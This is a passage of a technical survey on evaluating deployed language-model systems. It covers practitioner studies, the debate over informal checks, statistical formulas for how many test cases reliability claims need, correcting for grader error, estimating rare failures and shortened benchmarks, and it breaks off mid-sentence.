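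Microsoft's teams also relied on what happened after the first release, and every team interviewed gave new features to small groups before widening access. A company safety board had to approve each feature built on a language model and had to reapprove it after a major change, such as a new model. Nearly half the survey's respondents (49.7%) saw a significant disparity between the measures they used before release and those they used after it. This result is directly relevant to predictive validity, but it reflects respondents' opinions and does not show how large the disparity was.

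Smaller companies have fewer resources for testing. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 start-ups. In 19 of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and 17 had low confidence that their latest change had improved the product. In the JetBrains interviews, engineers without a background in machine learning often tried a prototype themselves, shipped it and waited for complaints, which may partly explain the low confidence. JetBrains sells tools to such engineers and was introducing one for this problem, so it had an interest in finding a need for it.

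### Results that don't point to a repair

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom described teams that had evaluation results but couldn't turn them into improvements, often because they couldn't tell which part of the system had caused a failure. The researchers call this the "results-actionability gap." Interviewers for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) had already asked practitioners whether stakeholders could act on their measurements.

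Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers flood damage. The search step (retrieval) may have fetched last year's policy, the written instructions (the prompt) may have put too much emphasis on sounding reassuring, or the model may have missed an exclusion in the text it was given. Each cause needs a different repair, but the test records the same error for all three. The team could narrow down the cause by asking the question again and supplying the correct policy text by hand. If the error disappears, retrieval probably caused it. One interviewee had to build a separate set of tests to locate faults like this, because the fault could lie in a combination of six components.

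Feedback from people can be just as hard to use. A younger Black woman who tested one chatbot found it patronising, which had not occurred to its makers. They accepted the criticism but did not know whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect. This is sound advice, but random variation can hide the effect of a small change. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) is a study of people who build software engineering agents, based on 20 interviews and 80 survey responses. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees had no reliable way to tell whether their agent's output was good. One had run the same model in the same scaffold twice and got different scores, and couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or from a flaw in the design. Even if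 the team changes nothing, the supplier may update the model, so last month's result is not always a fair baseline.

But a team can delay a release without knowing the cause of a failure. In some of the cases that van der Maden and colleagues place under this heading, the problem was that the team was unwilling to decide. One interviewee's team measured "groundedness", or how far the answers rested on the retrieved documents. The interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product if scores were bad. The best answer was that the team would watch for trends. Better diagnosis would not have helped. The researchers advise teams to write down each component's most likely failure, how they would detect it and what they could adjust. A team should also write down the failure rate at which it will hold the product back, and agree on it before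 seeing the score.

### The dispute over informal checks

Researchers disagree about whether informal checks are a stopgap. Nahar and colleagues treat manual testing largely as a burden because it is slow and inconsistent, and they report that some teams that delayed automation to move quickly later regretted it. On this view, teams will rely less on impressions as they get better measures and tools. Van der Maden and colleagues reply that informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to unpredictable, general-purpose systems, and that researchers should help teams make it more systematic.

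The argument that teams need informal evaluation is strongest where no correct answer exists. Users can legitimately disagree about whether a joke is funny or a reply condescending. A fixed test also can't cover a failure that nobody has imagined. One interviewee in Hardy and colleagues' study valued "vibes-based" evaluation because, unlike most current benchmarks, it would still work on a new type of model. Informal impressions can also give a useful warning, as when some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about a 2025 ChatGPT update that the company released and soon withdrew.

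But many teams check by hand for more ordinary reasons. The JetBrains engineers did so because they did not know how to build a test set, which they could be taught. Nahar and colleagues found Microsoft teams asking a language model to judge even qualities that are easy to check exactly, such as whether generated code has valid syntax. Some of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed also did not see their methods as a settled adaptation. Eleven were trying to make them repeatable, and one called the current state "not at all scientific".

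Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, tried to make vibe checks repeatable. They first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had encountered one that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores, though the survey did not establish whether the feeling or the score was more accurate. The researchers then rewrote standard coding problems for four imagined users, from beginner to advanced, and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. In one pairing judged for the beginner, a model won 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. It won 6% when the problems were reworded without regard to the user. This suggests that the way a user asks can reverse a comparison, but the judges were language models and no real beginners took part.

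This experiment supports writing informal checks down rather than abandoning them. Both camps could accept that, but they would still disagree about how much would be left to human judgement once a team had turned its impressions into recorded cases and criteria. For a release decision, the more serious weakness of an informal check is its small size. It can reveal a kind of failure, but it is a poor way to learn how often that failure happens. Someone who tries 30 questions on the insurer's model A, which gives a false assurance 1% of the time, has about a 74% chance of seeing no false assurances.

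### How far to trust these accounts

Interviews are useful for learning what teams find difficult and why they choose one method over another, but they are a poor way to estimate how many teams do each thing. Most of these researchers recruited at least partly through professional networks or social media, which favours people already interested in evaluation. The Microsoft survey had a response rate below 3%. Pan and colleagues restricted their main analysis to agents in use or on trial, which leaves out teams that had abandoned a product. They also warn against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Even so, heavy reliance on manual checking was found at Microsoft, among start-ups and in the JetBrains survey, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

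People may also describe their work as more orderly than it is, and none of the researchers watched them do it. High ratings for usefulness don't show that a method is accurate, or even that the people using it trust it. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 75.3% of respondents rated a group of cost-saving practices effective, including testing on a representative subset of cases, but they had not compared the subset's results with those of a full test. At Microsoft, 50.6% of respondents had tried using a language model as a grader and only 3.3% had found it no use, yet 65.6% agreed that evaluations by language models were unreliable.

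Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test how well the practices work. None of the other interviews and surveys counted how many failures a team's checks caught before release and how many they missed. That would require a record of each check's results before launch and a log of failures afterwards. In Lu and colleagues' survey, 11.1% of the companies relied entirely on user feedback after launch, so they had no pre-launch results to compare.

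## Statistical theory: how many test cases a reliability claim needs

Thirty questions are too few to show how often the insurer's assistant gives a false assurance. Statistical formulas give the number needed, provided the test cases are a random sample of the system's real use.

### The uncertainty of a pass rate

Suppose a system passes 85 of 100 cases. Another 100 cases from the same source would probably give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores vary:

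standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 85 of 100 test cases, the standard error of its pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3.6 percentage points, where p is the pass rate and n is the number of cases. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 85% plus or minus 7 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. A margin of one point takes about 4,900 cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

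This interval assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which holds well only for large samples. If a system passes 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true pass rates. With 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising:

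(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all pass rates as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. For 85 passes in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, so the choice of formula changes the limits by little more than a percentage point. For 20 out of 20, both methods put the lower limit at about 84%. The choice therefore matters most for scores close to 100%, which are the scores a release team hopes for.

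### Failures that never appeared

If a system fails at a rate r, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

A hundred clean cases are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. The number of cases rises quickly for stricter claims, and rises further if one case fails:

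| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. If the insurer demands 2,995 cases without a failure, a system with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the claimed maximum, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. The insurer can reduce that risk by allowing one or two failures and running more cases, but it has to set the number of allowed failures before it sees any results.

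### Comparing two models

To tell a pass rate of 85% from one of 88%, a team has to decide how often it will accept being wrong. By convention, it allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference between equally good models, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If each model answers its own separate sample, the number of cases per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

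The difference, δ, is 0.03, so each model needs about 2,030 cases.

Giving both models the same cases is cheaper. A case that both pass, or both fail, carries no information about which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, so the uncertainty depends on d, the share of cases on which exactly one model passes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

If the models disagree on 10% of cases, the team needs about 870 shared cases. The better model alone should pass about 57 of them, and the other model alone about 30. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two designs on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the shared design reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15. In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, but the calculation contains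 an error in the variance. The stated assumptions give about 730.

Small tests can detect only large differences. If a team tests two models on the same 100 cases and they disagree on 10% of them, it has 80% power to detect only gaps of about nine points or more. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of request routing in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language. At its stricter 1% significance threshold, two models that disagree on a quarter of the items would have to differ by 34 points for a team to detect the gap, so the benchmark does not rank models within a language.

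Adopters often have the opposite question: like Butts with the bus chatbot, they want to know that a cheaper model is no worse than the current one. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish that, since a small test will usually fail to find one. The team has to choose a margin m, the largest loss that it would accept. If the models are in fact equally good, the number of shared cases needed to show that the cheaper one is not worse by more than m is:

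n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

With a margin of two points and 10% disagreement, the formula gives about 1,550 cases. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for the stricter claim that two models differ by no more than m in either direction, but for that claim the formula gives only about 60% power. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the power to 80% and the number of cases to about 2,140.

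### Repeated runs and related cases

A score varies with the model's randomness as well as with the choice of cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise. If a team runs each of n cases K times, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is:

variance = (data noise + prediction noise / K) / n

Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question then cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. For the same number of model calls, new cases always give an average at least as precise as repeats do. Repeats make sense when cases are expensive to write, or when the team wants to measure consistency itself, but they can't replace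 varied cases. If thirty cases are run 100 times each without a failure, the 3,000 runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only on those thirty cases.

Similar cases cause the same problem. Ten questions about one flood policy tell the insurer less than ten questions about ten policies, because the assistant may well get all of them right or all of them wrong. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

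design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ρ measures how strongly results from the same source agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent cases.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with arithmetic problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation between samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates were about as informative as 13 independent ones. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time.

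The loss is much smaller when a task's source has less influence on its result. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults discussed earlier, 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Qiu predicted that loss closely from the public results of ten other systems, and results from three would have been nearly as accurate. A team can therefore estimate ρ from tests of its previous version before it pays for new ones.

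### Succeeding every time

Some products have to succeed repeatedly. An agent that files claims every day is of little use if it works only on the first attempt. Researchers write the chance of k successes in a row as pass^k, as distinct from pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of r runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(r, k)

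C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that too many papers report only the single-run success rate, often from one run per task.

A team can't calculate pass^k, the chance of passing k attempts in a row, from the average success rate alone. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passes 69% of single attempts. If it had the same 69% chance on every task, it would pass eight times in a row only 5% of the time (0.69⁸). The measured figure is 44%, because the model passes some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash pass similar shares of single attempts, 29% and 28%, but over eight attempts Kimi falls to zero and Gemini only to 18%. A team that can restrict its product to tasks the model handles consistently would prefer Gemini.

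The leading models can also rank differently on repeated success than on single attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with a 58% success rate, but second on succeeding in all 20 runs, which it did on 47% of tasks.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero when an agent succeeds in every run of a task, even though the agent may still fail in later runs. By the formula for clean tests, eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31% on that task.

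### Stopping early

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the number of test cases does not depend on the results, so a team that stops testing once the answer looks clear cannot rely on one. If a team compares two equally good models after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, it will wrongly announce a difference about 19% of the time.

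A confidence sequence removes this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each case, made wide enough that there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the team can therefore stop testing at any point. At any given number of cases, however, the interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. *CELEUS* (2026) extends the method to tests that choose the most informative cases as they go.

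How much testing can be saved depends on how close the decision is. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used stored results from 395 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, to establish which models were in the top three. It needed 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were so far from the top that a few questions were enough to rule them out. When only the twenty best models were compared, it needed 31%. A release team deciding about a system close to its threshold should expect to need a share of the full evaluation closer to 31%, or to need all of it.

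Pilditch recommends a Bayesian rule, under which the team stops testing when its interval is narrow enough for the decision. Bayesian conclusions depend only on the prior assumptions and the data, so the reason for stopping does not change them. But unlike a confidence sequence, the rule does not guarantee that 95% of such intervals will contain the true rate, whatever that rate is. Pilditch also assumes that the cases come from a well-defined population and that the model stays the same during the test, which would not hold if the supplier updated the model halfway through.

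If a test allows no failures, the team can stop at the first one without any special method, because the result can't change after that. A system that fails 1% of the time will, on average, first fail at about the hundredth of the 2,995 cases. The team can't pass a system early in the same way. It also can't keep drawing new samples until one has no failures, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

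### Mistakes by the grader

So far the formulas have assumed that the grader is always right. Two numbers describe a grader that isn't: sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that the insurer's assistant fails on 0.1% of questions and that the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the insurer would see:

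| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Over nine flags in ten are false, and the apparent failure rate is 1.089%, about eleven times the true one. If the insurer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can recover the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

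true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

In practice, the insurer has to estimate both numbers by having people label a calibration set of outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. The method works well when failures are common. In one of the paper's examples, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones and marks 30% of the test as correct. About 200 human labels are then enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

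The correction works badly when failures are rare, because a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can be larger than the failure rate being measured. If the insurer estimates the 1% false-alarm rate from 1,000 acceptable outputs, the corrected failure rate is uncertain by about 0.7 points in each direction, seven times the failure rate. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.05 points would take about 190,000 human labels.

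Having people check the flags takes far less work. In a test of 3,000 outputs, the grader would raise about 33. If people found no real failures among them, the insurer would only have to allow for failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches 90% of real failures, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% then takes about 3,330 cases instead of 3,000. If it catches only 20%, about 15,000 cases are needed, so the insurer still has to know what share of failures the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader for transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported no failures on one batch. Without human labels, that report of no failures places no limit on the true failure rate.

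Researchers disagree about how best to correct for grader error when failures are common. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes unstable when the grader is close to guessing, so that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. It also considers PPI++, which adjusts the average of the human labels using the difference between the grader's average marks on the test and on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues reply that such alternatives can be biased if the calibration set differs from the test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula stays accurate as long as sensitivity and specificity do not change. A team that reuses old human labels for a new model has more reason to worry about that bias.

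### Estimating rare failures

For very rare failures, ordinary sampling soon becomes unaffordable. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take 10 million samples. One way to save samples is to test risky inputs more often than they occur and then correct for it. Each failure counts with a weight:

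weight = share of the input in real use / share of the input in the test

Suppose that 2% of the insurer's questions concern floods, but the team makes flood questions half of a 2,000-case test. The model fails on 40 of the 1,000 flood questions and none of the other 1,000. Each flood failure has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.04 / 2,000, or 0.08%. But 1,000 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3% on the other subjects, so the true total could be nearly 0.4%. The method greatly reduces the number of cases needed only if the team has good reason to think that nearly all failures are in the subjects it oversamples.

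Kim and colleagues automated the search for risky inputs. They used arithmetic problems, each with about 100,000 versions made by varying the names and numbers. The program first sampled versions evenly, then repeatedly shifted its sampling towards values that had produced failures, while still drawing some versions from the original mix so that no sample's weight became too large. Failures were concentrated on certain values, such as the fraction 2/7, which appeared in 82% of a small model's failures on one problem. In most of the experiments, the method needed less than half as many samples as even sampling, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer. Where errors were scattered, it saved almost no samples. The researchers also took a majority vote over several answers, which removes scattered errors, so a product that gives each customer a single answer may gain less from the method.

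A developer can oversample risky outputs instead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of five small models to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results to match the original models. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most adopters do not have.

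Both versions fail if the altered sampling misses some of the ways the system goes wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that a few samples can then receive enormous weights, or the estimate can collapse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that existing methods sometimes return zero for the rarest failures, which a team could mistake for safety.

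Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst cases seen in the test. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
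4. Extend the line to the share that matches the planned use, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The result is a forecast of how likely the behaviour is on the worst query in use. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In tests on requests for dangerous information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, and 34% were too low. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. With a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, 72% of the forecasts were too low.

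Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer about a behaviour that testing has not yet produced, but not enough for the insurer to tell a 0.1% failure rate from 1%. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, and Jones and colleagues checked it against simulated use at most a thousand times larger than the test. They assume that queries in use come from the same source as test queries.

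### When the test cases differ from use

All the formulas apply only to the population the test cases came from. If 1% of customers' questions are of a kind that the insurer's test lacks, and the assistant fails on a tenth of those, they add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, which is as much as the 0.1% claim allows in total. Another 3,000 cases from the same source would not reveal these failures.

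Reweighting can correct a difference that the team knows about, such as too few questions on floods, but not the omission of a whole kind of question or a change that nobody has noticed. Even small changes can matter. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the models under test, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. The ImageNet models also lost far more accuracy on new photographs than chance would produce in a test of that size.

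A random sample of recent real conversations comes closest to meeting the assumption. A team replacing one model with another may have such a sample, but a team launching a new product has to rely on a trial with a few users or on questions it invents. Even real conversations go out of date, because people ask a more capable model for different things and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. A team cannot calculate the size of the resulting error from the test results alone, so it has to compare those results with failures recorded in use.

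## Experiments with shortened benchmarks

Few teams can run thousands of cases on every new version, so researchers have looked for small sets of items that can stand in for a whole benchmark. They choose a test subset using the answers of source models, which have already answered every item. They then run a new model on the subset alone and predict its score on the full benchmark. To check a method, they set aside some models whose full scores they know and compare the predictions with those scores. Because the answers are already recorded, these experiments need little new computation and can cover hundreds of models. They do not test how well the benchmark itself predicts performance in use.

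### Grouping similar items

If the same models pass two items and the same models fail them, running both adds little. Anchor Points, a method that Vivek and colleagues published in 2024, exploits this overlap. In this invented example, four source models have answered six items (1 means correct):

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | I |
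| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | I |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | I |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | II |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | II |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | III |

A clustering program groups items with similar patterns and keeps the most central item of each group. For example, six items might form groups of three, two and one, represented by items 1, 4 and 6. The new model answers only those three items, and each answer is weighted by the size of its group. If the model gets items 1 and 6 right and item 4 wrong, its predicted score is 3/6 + 0 + 1/6, or 67%.

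In practice, the item chosen from a group may have to represent many that only roughly resemble it. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used Anchor Points to choose 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Nearly half the groups contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups held half of all the items. A lucky answer to the item representing a large group can noticeably raise the predicted score.

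### Item response theory and adaptive tests

Educational testers have long had to shorten exams, and item response theory is their main tool. It is a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. The two-parameter version gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability, α measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and β sets the difficulty. A model with ability β/α has an even chance of answering correctly. If α and β are both 2, the chance is 12% for a model with ability 0, 50% for one with ability 1 and 88% for one with ability 2.

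tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, made this approach popular for language models. It works in five steps:

1. Fit the formula to the source models' answers, which gives α and β for every item.
2. Group items with similar values and keep the most central item of each group.
3. Run the new model on those items and find the ability that best explains its answers.
4. Use the formula to estimate its chance of success on every item it did not answer.
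5. Blend the resulting score with a group-weighted average like the one in Anchor Points. The average gets more weight when the subset is large, or when the formula has predicted other models poorly.

An adaptive test goes further and chooses each item based on the answers so far. Under the two-parameter formula, the information an item gives about a model's ability is α² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when the model has a 50% chance of passing. With α at 2, such an item gives 1 unit of information, while one that the model has an 88% chance of passing gives 0.42. The program therefore starts with a medium-difficulty item, moves to harder items after successes and easier ones after failures, and stops when the ability estimate is precise enough. ATLAS, an adaptive test that Li and colleagues published in 2025, needed only 41 items to come close to the ability estimate from the full HellaSwag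 benchmark, which has several thousand items about everyday situations.

To get this saving, the program must wait for one answer before it can choose the next item, so a team can't run the whole test at once. Two candidate models will also usually answer different items, so the team loses the advantage of comparing them on shared cases.

### Choosing items that predict the total

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, argue that the problem is an old one in statistics: pick a few variables, then use them to predict another. Their method starts with the item whose results reveal most about the source models' total scores. It then repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of:

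information about the total score / average overlap with the items already chosen

Both quantities are forms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one result reduces uncertainty about another. Dividing by the overlap keeps the program from choosing many versions of the same good item.

For the prediction, they fit a regression to the source models' results:

predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

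Each x is 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed, and each w is a weight. There may be far more items than source models, so the method penalises large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. The best version also gives weights to pairs of items, since passing two particular items together may be more informative than passing each separately.

The researchers tested this on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for 448 models. With 30 source models and a tenth of the items, the average error was 1.5 percentage points. The error was 2.8 points for the average score on a random sample of the same size, and 3.8 points for Anchor Points. Much of the gain came from the regression. When the researchers kept the items that Anchor Points had chosen but replaced its weighted average with their regression, its results improved greatly.

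### How small a subset can be

Yauney and colleagues defined the minimum detectable accuracy difference because an average error does not show whether a subset can correctly rank two models. This difference is the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which the subset ranks the better model first at least 80% of the time. To measure it, they sorted pairs of models into half-point bands by the size of the gap and counted how often the subset and the full benchmark gave the same ranking in each band. They repeated this 50 times with different splits of the items and models.

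With ten items, no method could consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. The limit was 3 points on MMLU, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and 6.5 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Anchor Points did best at this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks could consistently rank models only if they were at least 12.5 points apart, and random sampling only if they were at least 20 points apart. But by about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could detect gaps of 2 points or less.

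The 80% standard is lenient, because guessing would be right half the time and one comparison in five may still be wrong. Suppose two models are 2 points apart and disagree on 10% of the items. About 180 random items are enough to rank the better one first 80% of the time. The earlier formula for shared cases, which also requires statistical significance, gives about 1,960. A team that uses 250 items to choose between two models will probably pick the better one, but it has not established that one is better.

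The models being compared also usually have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points of each other. Short subsets are better at finding an outstanding model, because its score is far above most of the others.

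### Predicting one benchmark from others

A team can also skip whole benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who counted the benchmarks in recent releases, built a predictor called BenchPress in June 2026. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but found only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores. BenchPress fills in the rest by matrix completion, which works because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. A tiny invented table shows the idea:

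| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| New model | 40 | 20 | ? |

Every known score equals the model's strength times the benchmark's weight, if the models have strengths of 4, 3 and 2 and the benchmarks have weights of 20, 10 and 15. The missing score should then be 2 × 15, or 30.

Real scores do not fit so neatly, and BenchPress uses two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. The procedure is:

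1. Convert each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), which stretches the ends of the scale, and put all the benchmarks on a common footing.
2. Work out how far each model and each benchmark lies above or below the overall average.
3. Explain what remains with two factors, so that the prediction is: overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The u values belong to the model and the v values to the benchmark.
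4. Find these values by holding the v values fixed while fitting the u values to the known scores, then doing the reverse, over and over.
5. Convert the predictions back to percentages.

One factor tracks general ability. The other separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. The main evidence for two factors is that predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two and got worse with three or more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in every complete block of the table. This is weaker evidence because the block with 13 benchmarks had only six models.

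When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. They then searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. With GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, the median error fell to 3.93 points, and a cheaper set of five gave 4.55. Both figures slightly understate the error, because the researchers chose and tested each set on the same table of scores and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

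The median error also doesn't show how large the worst errors can be. A prediction interval had to be about 27 points wide to have a 90% chance of containing the true score. BenchPress can flag some of its weaker predictions by checking how much different prediction methods disagree and how many similar models and benchmarks the table contains. The median error was 1.83 points among the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable. BenchPress is therefore useful for deciding which benchmarks to run, but a team would be unwise to substitute a predicted score for a result that decides the release.

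BenchPress uses only total scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also compares the text of models' stored answers, and can match answers to similar questions when two models never saw the same ones. In a test with 93 models and 18 tasks, a model's average on a single question per task was off by 29 points. Adding what the stored answers showed about similar models cut the error to 13 points. With eight questions per task, it cut the error from 9 points to 7. Stored answers therefore help most when a team has almost no new data.

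### When the new model is stronger

All these methods rely on the assumption that the new model resembles the source models. Bowyer and colleagues tested that assumption by using source models from the weaker half of the leaderboard to predict the scores of the top 30%. The subsets again contained a tenth of the items.

| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models | Pairs in the wrong order, similar models | Pairs in the wrong order, stronger models |
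|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items with regression | 1.5 points | 10.5 points | 8% | 24% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 1.9 | 3.7 | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13% | 16% |
| Plain random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 | 12% | 12% |
| Random sample with correction | 2.4 | 2.9 | 12% | 12% |

The method that was most accurate on models similar to the source models was the least accurate on stronger ones. It had selected items that separate weak models from mediocre ones, and a strong model may pass nearly all of those. Its regression had also been fitted without any high total scores, which pulled its predictions down towards the scores in the fitting data. Drawing the source models from the bottom 70%, which reaches the level of the tested models, reduced the error only to 7.6 points.

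A plain random sample has no such history to mislead it. The only method that did better was a random sample with a correction, which Zhang and colleagues had designed for this situation. It uses the source models' answers to predict how the new model will do on every item, then adjusts the sample's score only for the difference between the items drawn and the rest:

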